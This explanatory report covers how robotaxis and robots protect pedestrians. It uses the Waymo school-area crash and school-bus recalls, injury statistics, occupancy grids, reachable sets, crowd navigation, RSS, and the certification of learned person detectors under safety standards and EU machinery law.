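The girl had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police initially recorded none. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

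Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so on these figures the car's fast reaction made the crash much less dangerous.

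But Waymo's comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for the street during drop-off hours. It reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful human driver might have been going slower than 17 mph before the girl appeared.

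### Stopping within the visible distance

A car needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v² / 2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.3 seconds for a computer or 0.6 seconds for a very alert human. These values are illustrative, not measurements from Santa Monica, but they roughly reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds.

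| Driver and speed | Stopping distance | Result if a child appears 6 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Computer at 17 mph | 6.4 m | Hits the child at about 5 mph |
| Human at 17 mph | 8.7 m | Hits the child at about 14 mph |
| Computer at 10 mph | 2.8 m | Stops 3.2 m short |
| Human at 10 mph | 4.1 m | Stops 1.9 m short |

The computer at 17 mph hits the child even though it reacts twice as fast as the human, who avoids the child at 10 mph. Driving slower shortens both the distance covered before braking and the braking distance, which increases with the square of the speed.

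Even a slightly lower speed might have prevented the crash. The girl crossed in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Under the same assumptions, a computer driving at 15 mph would stop in 5.2 metres and just miss the child. This margin is too small to prove that driving at 15 mph would have prevented the real crash, but it supports NHTSA's decision to examine the car's speed before the girl appeared.

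Slowing from 17 mph to 10 mph to pass a 100-metre queue adds only about 9 seconds. The delay would be much greater if a car slowed to 10 mph beside every parked vehicle in a city, so it has to slow down only where a hidden child is likely.

Ordinary emergency braking cannot be relied on to protect a person who steps out from between parked cars. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four new cars with a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars. At 20 mph, the cars hit it in 89% of the runs. Newer systems may do better, but a car still needs some distance to stop.

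### Slowing for people out of sight

A presence sensor can't provide this caution, because it responds only to what it detects. Avoiding obstacles of every type isn't enough either, since an SUV standing in the opposite lane is not in the car's way. To slow down beside the queue in Santa Monica, a car needs information about people it has not detected, for instance that parents drop off children at that hour and that children run between cars.

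School speed limits mark places where the authorities have judged that children are likely to be, and a car needs only a map, a clock and software that obeys the limit. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. But the girl in Santa Monica crossed just outside a school zone. To slow down there, a car has to plan for hidden pedestrians by itself.

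School bus laws similarly require drivers to stop when a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, even if no child is in sight, because a child may be about to step out from in front of it. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's compliance with these laws in October 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

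In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that August, which improved how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

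The recall report notes that no collision occurred and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians remained "fully functional" as the cars passed the buses. Neither fact is very reassuring, because a child in front of a bus may be hidden from any driver or sensor until it is too late to brake, which is why the law requires drivers to stop.

Waymo installed new software on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo coming the other way stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

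Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were no better that morning. But the Waymo had already stopped correctly, and it drove on because of one mistaken answer. Waiting until the bus retracted its arms would have caused only a short delay.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding of a defect, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The Austin incident suggests one reason the repair may have fallen short. New software could have corrected the faulty prediction without preventing a remote worker's error.

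### Pedestrian injuries per mile

These incidents show how robotaxis fail, but not how often they injure people. The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Regardless of fault, they were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one every 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 93 such crashes over the same distance, or one every 2.9 million miles. The Santa Monica crash meets Waymo's definition because the girl had minor injuries.

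Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and traffic volumes in the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

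Kusano and colleagues used this method in a peer-reviewed paper in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The result has held up as the distance has grown almost fivefold.

With only seven crashes, chance could have affected the result. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of seven runs from about 3 to 14, which still puts the reduction between 84% and 97%. The allowance for unreported crashes is also uncertain, but without it the expected number of human crashes falls to about 63 and the reduction is still 89%.

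A better objection is that the comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The figures show that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than average drivers do, but not that the cars are safer than careful, sober drivers. Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, although outsiders can check the calculations against public data.

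The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes another objection, from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023 alone. This objection is weak for injuries, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars would have had at the human rate, but it is stronger for deaths. About 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads in 2023, so at the national average rate, human drivers would kill fewer than one pedestrian in 271 million miles. Even no pedestrian deaths over that distance would be little evidence that Waymo's cars kill pedestrians less often than human drivers do.

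The injury count also leaves out near misses. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not affect the figures, even if a child was about to step out. So Waymo can have a very good injury record and still need to fix how its cars behave around school buses.

Waymo's figures also don't apply to other companies, whose cars use different sensors and software. In Zhuzhou, China, a robotaxi run by the company Hello was involved in a crash that injured or endangered people outside the car, judging by the title of *哈啰无人出租之前出过撞人事故，现在安全达标了吗？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). The article is AI-generated and doesn't describe the injuries or the cause, so it can't be used to compare Chinese robotaxis with American ones.

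## Avoiding any obstacle or predicting what people will do

Once a machine detects something nearby, its software can protect people in two ways. Class-agnostic avoidance, which triggered the Cruise taxi's late braking, keeps the machine out of any space that is occupied or could soon be, whatever the obstacle is. Intent prediction identifies who is there and estimates what they intend to do, so a car can give way to someone about to cross and drive past someone waiting for a bus. Many systems combine the two because avoidance alone makes a machine too cautious to be useful among people, and prediction is sometimes wrong.

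### Which space is occupied

An occupancy grid divides the ground around a vehicle into small squares, perhaps 20 cm across, and stores the probability that each one contains something. Every lidar pulse updates the squares along its path. If a pulse returns from 15 metres away, it raises the probability for the square at that distance and lowers it for the squares in front. The squares behind keep their old values because the pulse never reached them.

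The calculation is easiest in odds. A square with unknown contents starts at odds of 1 to 1. If a return is four times as likely from an occupied square as from an empty one, the first return raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second independent return raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. A pedestrian appears as a patch of occupied squares within a few scans, and the software doesn't have to classify it. A basic grid doesn't record movement, so some versions also estimate a velocity for each square.

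An occupancy network is a neural network that estimates, often from camera images, which small blocks of space around the car are filled. Engineers can train it on lidar measurements instead of labelled objects, so it can mark the space taken up by an overturned trailer as filled without having a category for trailers. But its output is still a learned estimate, and it may mark a space as empty when it contains an object unlike any in the training data or one hidden from the camera by glare.

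### A separate check beside the learned system

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a short mathematical argument that a car can avoid collisions without classifying obstacles. If obstacles occupy the areas O<sub>1</sub>, O<sub>2</sub> and so on, the car is safe as long as it stays outside all of them, which is the same as staying outside their union, O<sub>1</sub> ∪ O<sub>2</sub> ∪ …. The planner therefore needs only the outline of the combined area, regardless of which parts of it are people.

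The argument is sound, but it assumes that the obstacles' future positions are known. That works for a wall, which doesn't move. For a person, the software must either assume the worst case or predict where the person will go. Classifying the obstacle can improve that prediction, as Bansal and colleagues accept.

Their design runs a simple lidar program beside the car's learned detector. The program works outwards from the car, calculating the slope between consecutive lidar points, and marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If the learned detector has missed that obstacle and the car might hit it, the safety layer intervenes. Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could calculate how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at each distance, and therefore how fast the car may drive.

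With one of the lidars considered, the program can detect an object 75 metres away only if it is at least about 17 cm wide. As a rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold, which would reduce 75 metres to 75 cm. No car could drive safely with that range, so the check is useful in such fog only if it makes the car stop.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a similar arrangement. Zoox (2026) describes an extra collision-checking layer that has its own perception, checks whether the main system's planned path is safe, and can intervene. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, this layer combines geometric algorithms with deep learning. The geometric part is probably the more valuable safeguard, because two learned systems with similar training data may miss the same person.

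A collision check also protects only against the hazards its designers anticipated. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis three weeks before it published its description, because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. Collision checks are poorly suited to keeping a car out of smoke because smoke isn't solid.

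An earlier recall concerned a fault more like the one in the Cruise crash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped Zoox could, in rare cases, start moving while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. A grid that kept the space next to the car marked as occupied until a sensor confirmed it was empty would reduce this risk without needing to recognise people.

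### Everywhere a pedestrian could get to

A reachable set contains every place an object could get to in a given time. For a pedestrian who can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, it is a circle whose radius grows by 2 metres every second. After 3 seconds the circle has a radius of 6 metres and an area of about 113 square metres. A car that stays outside the growing circle can't hit the pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian intends, unless they move faster than 2 metres per second.

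The software has to redo this calculation before each control decision, typically every 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). It compares the car's position at each moment with the circle at the same moment, so the car may still drive through a place that the pedestrian could reach only later.

This guarantee makes a car very slow. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path could be in it after one second. To stop within that second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds can drive at no more than 4.9 metres per second, or 11 mph, so it would have to pass nearly every bus stop at that speed or slower.

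Assuming that people obey the law makes the set smaller. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how software can calculate all the space another car could occupy, then remove the parts it could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, such as a ban on overtaking. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachable sets to check manoeuvres proposed by a large language model, guarantees that the car avoids collisions only if other road users behave as its assumed rules and models allow. Assuming that pedestrians obey the law would be dangerous. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, so a car that made this assumption would have ruled out the path she was walking.

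*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) combines reachable sets with intent prediction. Its method sorts recorded pedestrian movements by type of behaviour, then calculates the set only from movements that match what the pedestrian seems to be doing now. The sets are smaller, but the software has to identify the behaviour correctly, and someone who suddenly stops waiting and runs may leave the set.

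### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, the circles soon overlap and cover the whole floor. If people are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square metre, and each can move at speed v, the share of the floor that nobody could reach by time t is e<sup>−ρπ(vt)²</sup>. The table uses a speed of 2 metres per second.

| Time ahead | Radius of each circle | Floor nobody could reach, one person per 10 m² | Floor nobody could reach, one person per m² |
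|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 73% | 4% |
| 1 s | 2 m | 28% | Almost none |
| 2 s | 4 m | 0.7% | None |
| 3 s | 6 m | Almost none | None |

A robot that moves only into space no person could reach cannot get through a dense crowd, so it stops or takes a long detour. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

Trautman and Krause found that prediction errors and uncertainty about individual people had little to do with why robots get stuck in crowds, even though more certain predictions leave larger gaps between the areas a robot must avoid. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. Even with exact predictions of where each of them will walk, the robot finds no way through, although they would have let it pass. In one test, a robot steering to keep clear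 of everyone hit a wall. People get through crowds because they adjust to each other, so a robot that predicts their paths as if it weren't there will underestimate how much room it has.

Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The software draws many possible futures, each containing one path for everybody, including the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each future by a factor for every pair at every moment:

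1 − αe<sup>−d/2h²</sup>

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they meet. This makes futures with collisions unlikely and those in which people make room more likely. The robot finds the most likely future, takes the next step of its own path in that future, then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

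In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested whether a robot moves more safely through a crowd when its planning software accounts for people cooperating to avoid collisions. The robot crossed 6 metres of a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology at lunchtime. In 488 runs, a planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control.

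An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. A robot that relies on people to make room for it has to detect them, and they also have to notice it. In crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, people could hardly see the original robot, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

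*Frozone* (2020) aimed to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming that people cooperate. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) simulated denser crowds in an arena 3 metres square. A geometric planner given everyone's exact position and velocity reached its goal without a collision in 95% of runs with 11 pedestrians but only 75% with 21, and it froze more often as the crowd grew. The planner's design assumes that others will also move to avoid collisions, but this assumption did not prevent freezing.

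The researchers' own learned software succeeded in 96% of runs with 11 pedestrians and 86% with 21. It nearly always reached its goal, so most failures were collisions. For a heavy robot, colliding with someone in about one run in seven would be much worse than freezing. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed rules, so they are a poor guide to what real people would do.

Real people may not make room for a robot at all. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people, two at a time, build towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove among them. The researchers scored how much each person and the robot did to avoid an impending collision, giving negative scores for moving towards one.

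| Site and robot | Robot's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 24.5 kg robot | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse, 227 kg robot | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites the robot did more than the people to avoid collisions, so a robot that predicted people would do half the work would have been wrong. In Michigan, people's movements made collisions slightly harder to avoid. People may give way more readily to a large robot, although the two groups also differed in age and nationality.

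### Predicting what people intend

An intent predictor can use much more than a person's position. A turned body, a raised foot or a glance at the traffic may show that someone is about to cross. The road layout also helps, because someone beside a crosswalk is more likely to cross than someone at a bus stop. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* notes that pedestrians often cross after making eye contact with the driver, a signal unavailable when the car has no driver.

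Prediction software usually produces several possible paths, each with a probability. In the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues first recorded where people lingered, which roughly matched the places serving food. Their software then drew possible routes between these places for each person and gave more weight to routes that fitted the person's movements so far.

The standard measure of accuracy is the average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions:

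ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖s<sub>t</sub> − s<sub>t</sub>*‖

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the predicted position at step t, s<sub>t</sub>* is the actual position, and T is the number of steps. Stratton and colleagues compared four methods that predicted 4.8 seconds ahead.

| Method | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| The person stays still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| The person keeps the same speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
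| A neural network trained on recorded pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| A planner that assumes cooperation | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Predicting that people would keep a constant speed and direction gave the smallest error at both sites. The neural network had been trained on pedestrians elsewhere and not adapted to a small, crowded room, so the result is better evidence of how such models perform in unfamiliar places than of how accurate they can become.

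More accurate prediction was associated with lower productivity, both for the people and for the team as a whole. A fifth version of the robot, which ignored people completely, led to higher team productivity than the neural network or the cooperative planner, though people found it less comfortable than the neural network version. Ignoring people was tolerable here because the robot never exceeded 0.3 metres per second, about a fifth of walking speed, so the result is weak evidence about cars.

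An average error also hides mistakes about rare behaviour. Suppose one in ten people standing at a kerb steps out during the next 3 seconds, walking at 1.5 metres per second. Someone who steps out is on average 2.25 metres from the kerb over those 3 seconds. A predictor that always predicts waiting has an average error of 0.23 metres, while one that always predicts crossing has an error of about 2 metres. If one person in a hundred steps out, the first predictor's error falls to about 2 cm, but it is still wrong about every person who steps out and could be hit by the car.

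A predicted path can be accurate on average and still be dangerously wrong. Stratton and colleagues point out that a robot that underestimates someone's speed may calculate that it has time to pass in front of them, while another prediction with the same average error causes no trouble. Better prediction software can also introduce new errors, as Waymo's 2025 software did around stopped school buses.

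### Rules about reasonable behaviour

A designer can take a middle course between assuming the worst and predicting what each person will do, by defining reasonable behaviour and making the car safe for anyone who stays within it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

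They start from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car boxed in by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore requires that the car never cause an accident, and that it make allowance for other people's reasonable mistakes. For one car following another, it sets a minimum distance:

d<sub>min</sub> = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

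The rear car travels at v and the front car at u. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b, while the front car brakes at B. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car must stay 19.3 metres behind. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead, the rear car needs 22.1 metres, so it may hit the front car even though it obeyed the rule.

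Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars on a road with parallel lanes will not collide if they all follow the RSS rules. When another driver breaks the rules, a car must still avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. To plan that manoeuvre, it has to predict the other car's movement, though not the driver's intentions, and it does this by assuming that the other car will keep accelerating or braking as it is now.

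IEEE 2846, published by the standards body IEEE, lists the assumptions that such models must include. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Designers must set limits on the speed, change of heading and response time of a pedestrian crossing the road, possibly against a red signal. For road users who may be hidden at a junction, the limits include how fast they may accelerate.

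The overview gives these limits as symbols without values. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes how to choose values for a particular situation. The choice matters a lot, as published measurements of pedestrians show. The last column of the table assumes that a person appears from behind a parked van 2 metres from a car's path. It gives the highest speed from which the car could stop before the person reached that path, with the same braking and delay as in the 11 mph example.

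| Top speed from published studies | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.8 m/s | 1.1 s | 13 mph |
| Jogging, 4.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 mph |
| Jaywalking at a junction, 4.6 m/s | 0.43 s | 2 mph |
| Running, 12.4 m/s | 0.16 s | No speed is low enough |

A car that allowed for the fastest runner coming out from behind a parked van could never pass one, so the designer has to assume that pedestrians move more slowly. If the designer assumes walking speed and a child runs out at 4 metres per second, the car may obey every rule and still hit the child. The company can then argue that it was not responsible.

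*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) argues that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility and does not try to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. It adds that Mobileye's researchers do not disclose the assumptions behind their criteria or how they assess that risk. IEEE 2846 doesn't show that the remaining risk is reasonable either, because IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and says the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

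The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. A learned predictor that gives a running child a probability close to zero also has an assumption built into it, one that nobody can find by reading a rule. With a written limit, a regulator can at least demand a higher one outside a school, where children are likely to run.

### A plastic bag, a bicycle and a kerb

A plastic bag on the road and a crouching child can be about the same size. An occupancy grid marks the space as occupied in both cases, so the car brakes for both. A classifier could let the car drive over the bag, but it might also mistake the child for one. If hitting the child is H times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, and p is the probability that the object is a child, the car should brake when

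p > 1 / (H + 1)

If H is 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability is above 0.1%. Even a 99% probability that the object is a bag is far too low to justify not braking. The car can use categories to drive more carefully, but it should require very strong evidence before using one to ignore something solid in its path.

A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist but moves like a pedestrian. The danger is that the software may rely on the category it assigns instead of its measurements, as happened in Tempe. When it is unsure of the category, it can combine the reachable sets for both and avoid all of that space.

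Someone waiting at a kerb is harder to plan for because there is no movement to extrapolate. A car programmed to assume constant velocity treats the person as permanently still, while one programmed for the worst case slows to 11 mph. Predicting intent is most useful here, since a glance at the traffic or a step forward may be the only warning. The car can slow down before the prediction is certain. Going from 30 to 20 mph cuts its stopping distance from about 17 metres to 8 and is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

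Unnecessary hard braking can also injure people. According to a chronology that Zoox gave NHTSA, motorcycles ran into the back of two of its test cars in April 2024. In Las Vegas, the car had braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, the car had braked because it wrongly predicted that a motorcycle weaving through traffic would collide with it. Zoox considered the risk low, but updated the software and filed a recall in March 2025.

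Crashes like these are a good reason to slow down early and gently when a person might step out, but they don't justify withholding braking once someone is in the way, as Uber's software did. The person in front is usually in much greater danger than the driver behind. Zoox reported no further cases of either fault after April 2024, but that doesn't show whether the new software brakes too late for real pedestrians, so the company needs a separate test for people the software misses. In Zoox's simulations of rare emergencies, the robotaxi has to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

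## Certifying learned detection of people as a safety function

A company that wants a camera to stop a robot whenever a person comes near has to show how often the camera will fail to do so. Engineers have a well-established way to show this for switches, relays and light curtains, but it doesn't suit a detector trained on examples, which can miss a person even when every component is working.

### How engineers rate a safety function

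Standards grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. For a protective stop, a dangerous failure means the machine keeps running when it should stop. ISO 13849, the usual standard for machine controls, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL). *AI at work* (2021) explains that ISO 13849 derives from IEC 61508, so the two scales largely match.

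| Minimum average time between dangerous failures | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | a | None |
| 100,000 hours | b | SIL 1 |
| 330,000 hours | c | SIL 1 |
| 1 million hours | d | SIL 2 |
| 10 million hours | e | SIL 3 |

The 2011 edition of ISO's robot standard made performance level d (PL d) the default for a robot's safety functions. Ding and colleagues explain that an engineer works out a function's level from whether it has one channel or two, how long each channel lasts before it fails dangerously, what share of those failures the system detects, and how well it resists causes that would disable both channels at once.

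Suppose a contactor, a heavy switch, cuts the power to a robot's motors. Its maker's tests show that 10% of such contactors fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations, usually because the contacts weld together. If the robot uses the contactor 120,000 times a year, the mean time to a dangerous failure is 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 120,000), or about 108 years. That is roughly one dangerous failure per 950,000 hours, just short of PL d.

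A second contactor in the same circuit can still cut the power if the first one welds, and the controller detects the weld the next time it switches. The main remaining risk is that one cause, such as a voltage surge, welds both. If 2% of failures are of this kind, the pair fails about once in 47 million hours, which is good enough for PL e. The calculation works because engineers know the ways a contactor can fail and have counted how often it does.

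### Missing a person with nothing broken

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes how safety engineers changed their focus as safety functions came to include software. When these functions consisted only of hardware, engineers worried mainly about random failures, such as a worn contact. Software doesn't wear out, so they turned to systematic failures, which are caused by design mistakes and recur under the same conditions.

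Engineers usually guard against systematic failures by specifying exactly what a program must do and then checking it against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera, so a learned detector gets its behaviour from training images. Even if an inspector confirms that the processor runs the network correctly, the network may still miss a worker who is bending over with a sack on one shoulder.

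According to the technical report, mature safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list false negatives and misclassifications among the possible malfunctions of an AI system, so a failure to detect a person would count as a malfunction. One of their examples of a safety component is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot.

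### Three million hours without a miss

Without a list of faults to analyse, a maker can try to measure the failure rate directly. If dangerous misses happen at random at a rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−pT</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the maker needs a test so long that a detector with rate p would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a miss:

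e<sup>−pT</sup> = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

PL d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the test requires 3 million hours without a miss, which would take one camera running day and night 342 years. A thousand machines that each run 4,000 hours a year would finish in nine months. A single miss raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. The test takes 30 million hours for PL e and 300,000 hours for SIL 1.

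An hour in which nobody comes near the machine provides no evidence about missed people, so the maker has to convert the hourly target into one that a test can measure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a system that alerts pilots when their aircraft approaches a restricted part of an airport. The system's learned component only has to detect and classify the No Entry signs. If people enter a robot cell ten times an hour, PL d would allow one miss in 10 million entries, and the maker would need 30 million entries without a miss to show this.

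Counting images instead of entries is not a sound way to reach such a number, because consecutive images are not independent tests. They show the same person in the same clothes, posture and light, so whatever makes the detector fail in one image will probably make it fail in the next. A detector that misses a person in 1% of images and takes ten images a second could therefore miss someone for a whole second much more often than it would if the misses were independent, when this would almost never happen.

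The test hours must also resemble the hours of actual use. A camera tested above clean assembly benches in summer may fail in a foundry, or in winter when workers wear thick coats and hoods. Even a well-chosen sample provides little evidence about rare cases. If one entry in a thousand is by someone in a wheelchair, 30 million entries include 30,000 by wheelchair users. If the detector missed none of those, the test would show only that it misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 10,000, a guarantee a thousand times weaker than the one for people overall.

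Each software update weakens the evidence further, because a retrained network may miss people the old one detected, much as Waymo's 2025 release introduced new errors around school buses. On a strict view, the count of hours restarts with every release. A company with monthly releases would then need about 4,100 machines running continuously to collect 3 million hours before the next one. Replaying old recordings through the new software is much faster, but they contain only situations the cameras have already captured.

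Large fleets collect this much experience. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 mph, they drove their 271.3 million miles in about 18 million hours. Seven crashes that injured pedestrians would then be one every 2.6 million hours, a rate within PL d. The comparison is loose, because most missed detections don't injure anyone and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. Still, collecting enough data is a smaller obstacle for a large robotaxi company than for the maker of a factory camera.

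### What the standards ask for

The car industry was early to write a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO issued this standard, ISO 21448, as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) compares it with ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions in road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards from insufficient performance, such as a detector that misclassifies an object. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers have to make the known unsafe situations acceptably rare and search for unknown unsafe ones.

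ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned model, how to check its training data, and what to do after retraining, including validating and approving the model again. ISO concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project's developers must make their own argument that their system is safe. ISO must turn this provisional document into a standard within six years or withdraw it.

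ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies to all industries, rates an AI component by how it affects safety and by how well engineers can verify it. A person detector that stops a robot by itself has the highest usage level, A1. For verification, existing safety standards are enough in class I, class II requires extra methods on top of them, and in class III no known method would reduce the risk sufficiently. A deep learning model is likely to be in class II or III. The scheme also rules out learning during operation at level A1, so the maker has to freeze the model before anyone relies on it.

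A technical report only provides information, so ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that sets requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, describes the first part as covering AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The specification is still a draft. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

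UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its main author. The standard lists what the argument must address, including how the company will notice after launch that one of its assumptions was wrong, but sets no pass mark for detecting pedestrians. None of these documents gives a maximum miss rate, so two assessors could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same camera.

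### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, lists two groups of products that need special assessment. A notified body, which is an independent body approved by a government, must always take part in assessing the stricter group. This group includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Devices that detect people, such as light curtains, are in the other group. Their makers may assess the products themselves if they follow official European standards that cover every relevant requirement.

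The law doesn't define "self-evolving". Most detectors stop learning before they leave the factory, so the term, read literally, might not apply to them. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, thinks it probably does, because their behaviour still comes from learning. This reading would bring Intertek business, but it is plausible, since the risk of an unforeseen miss is the same whether or not the detector is still learning.

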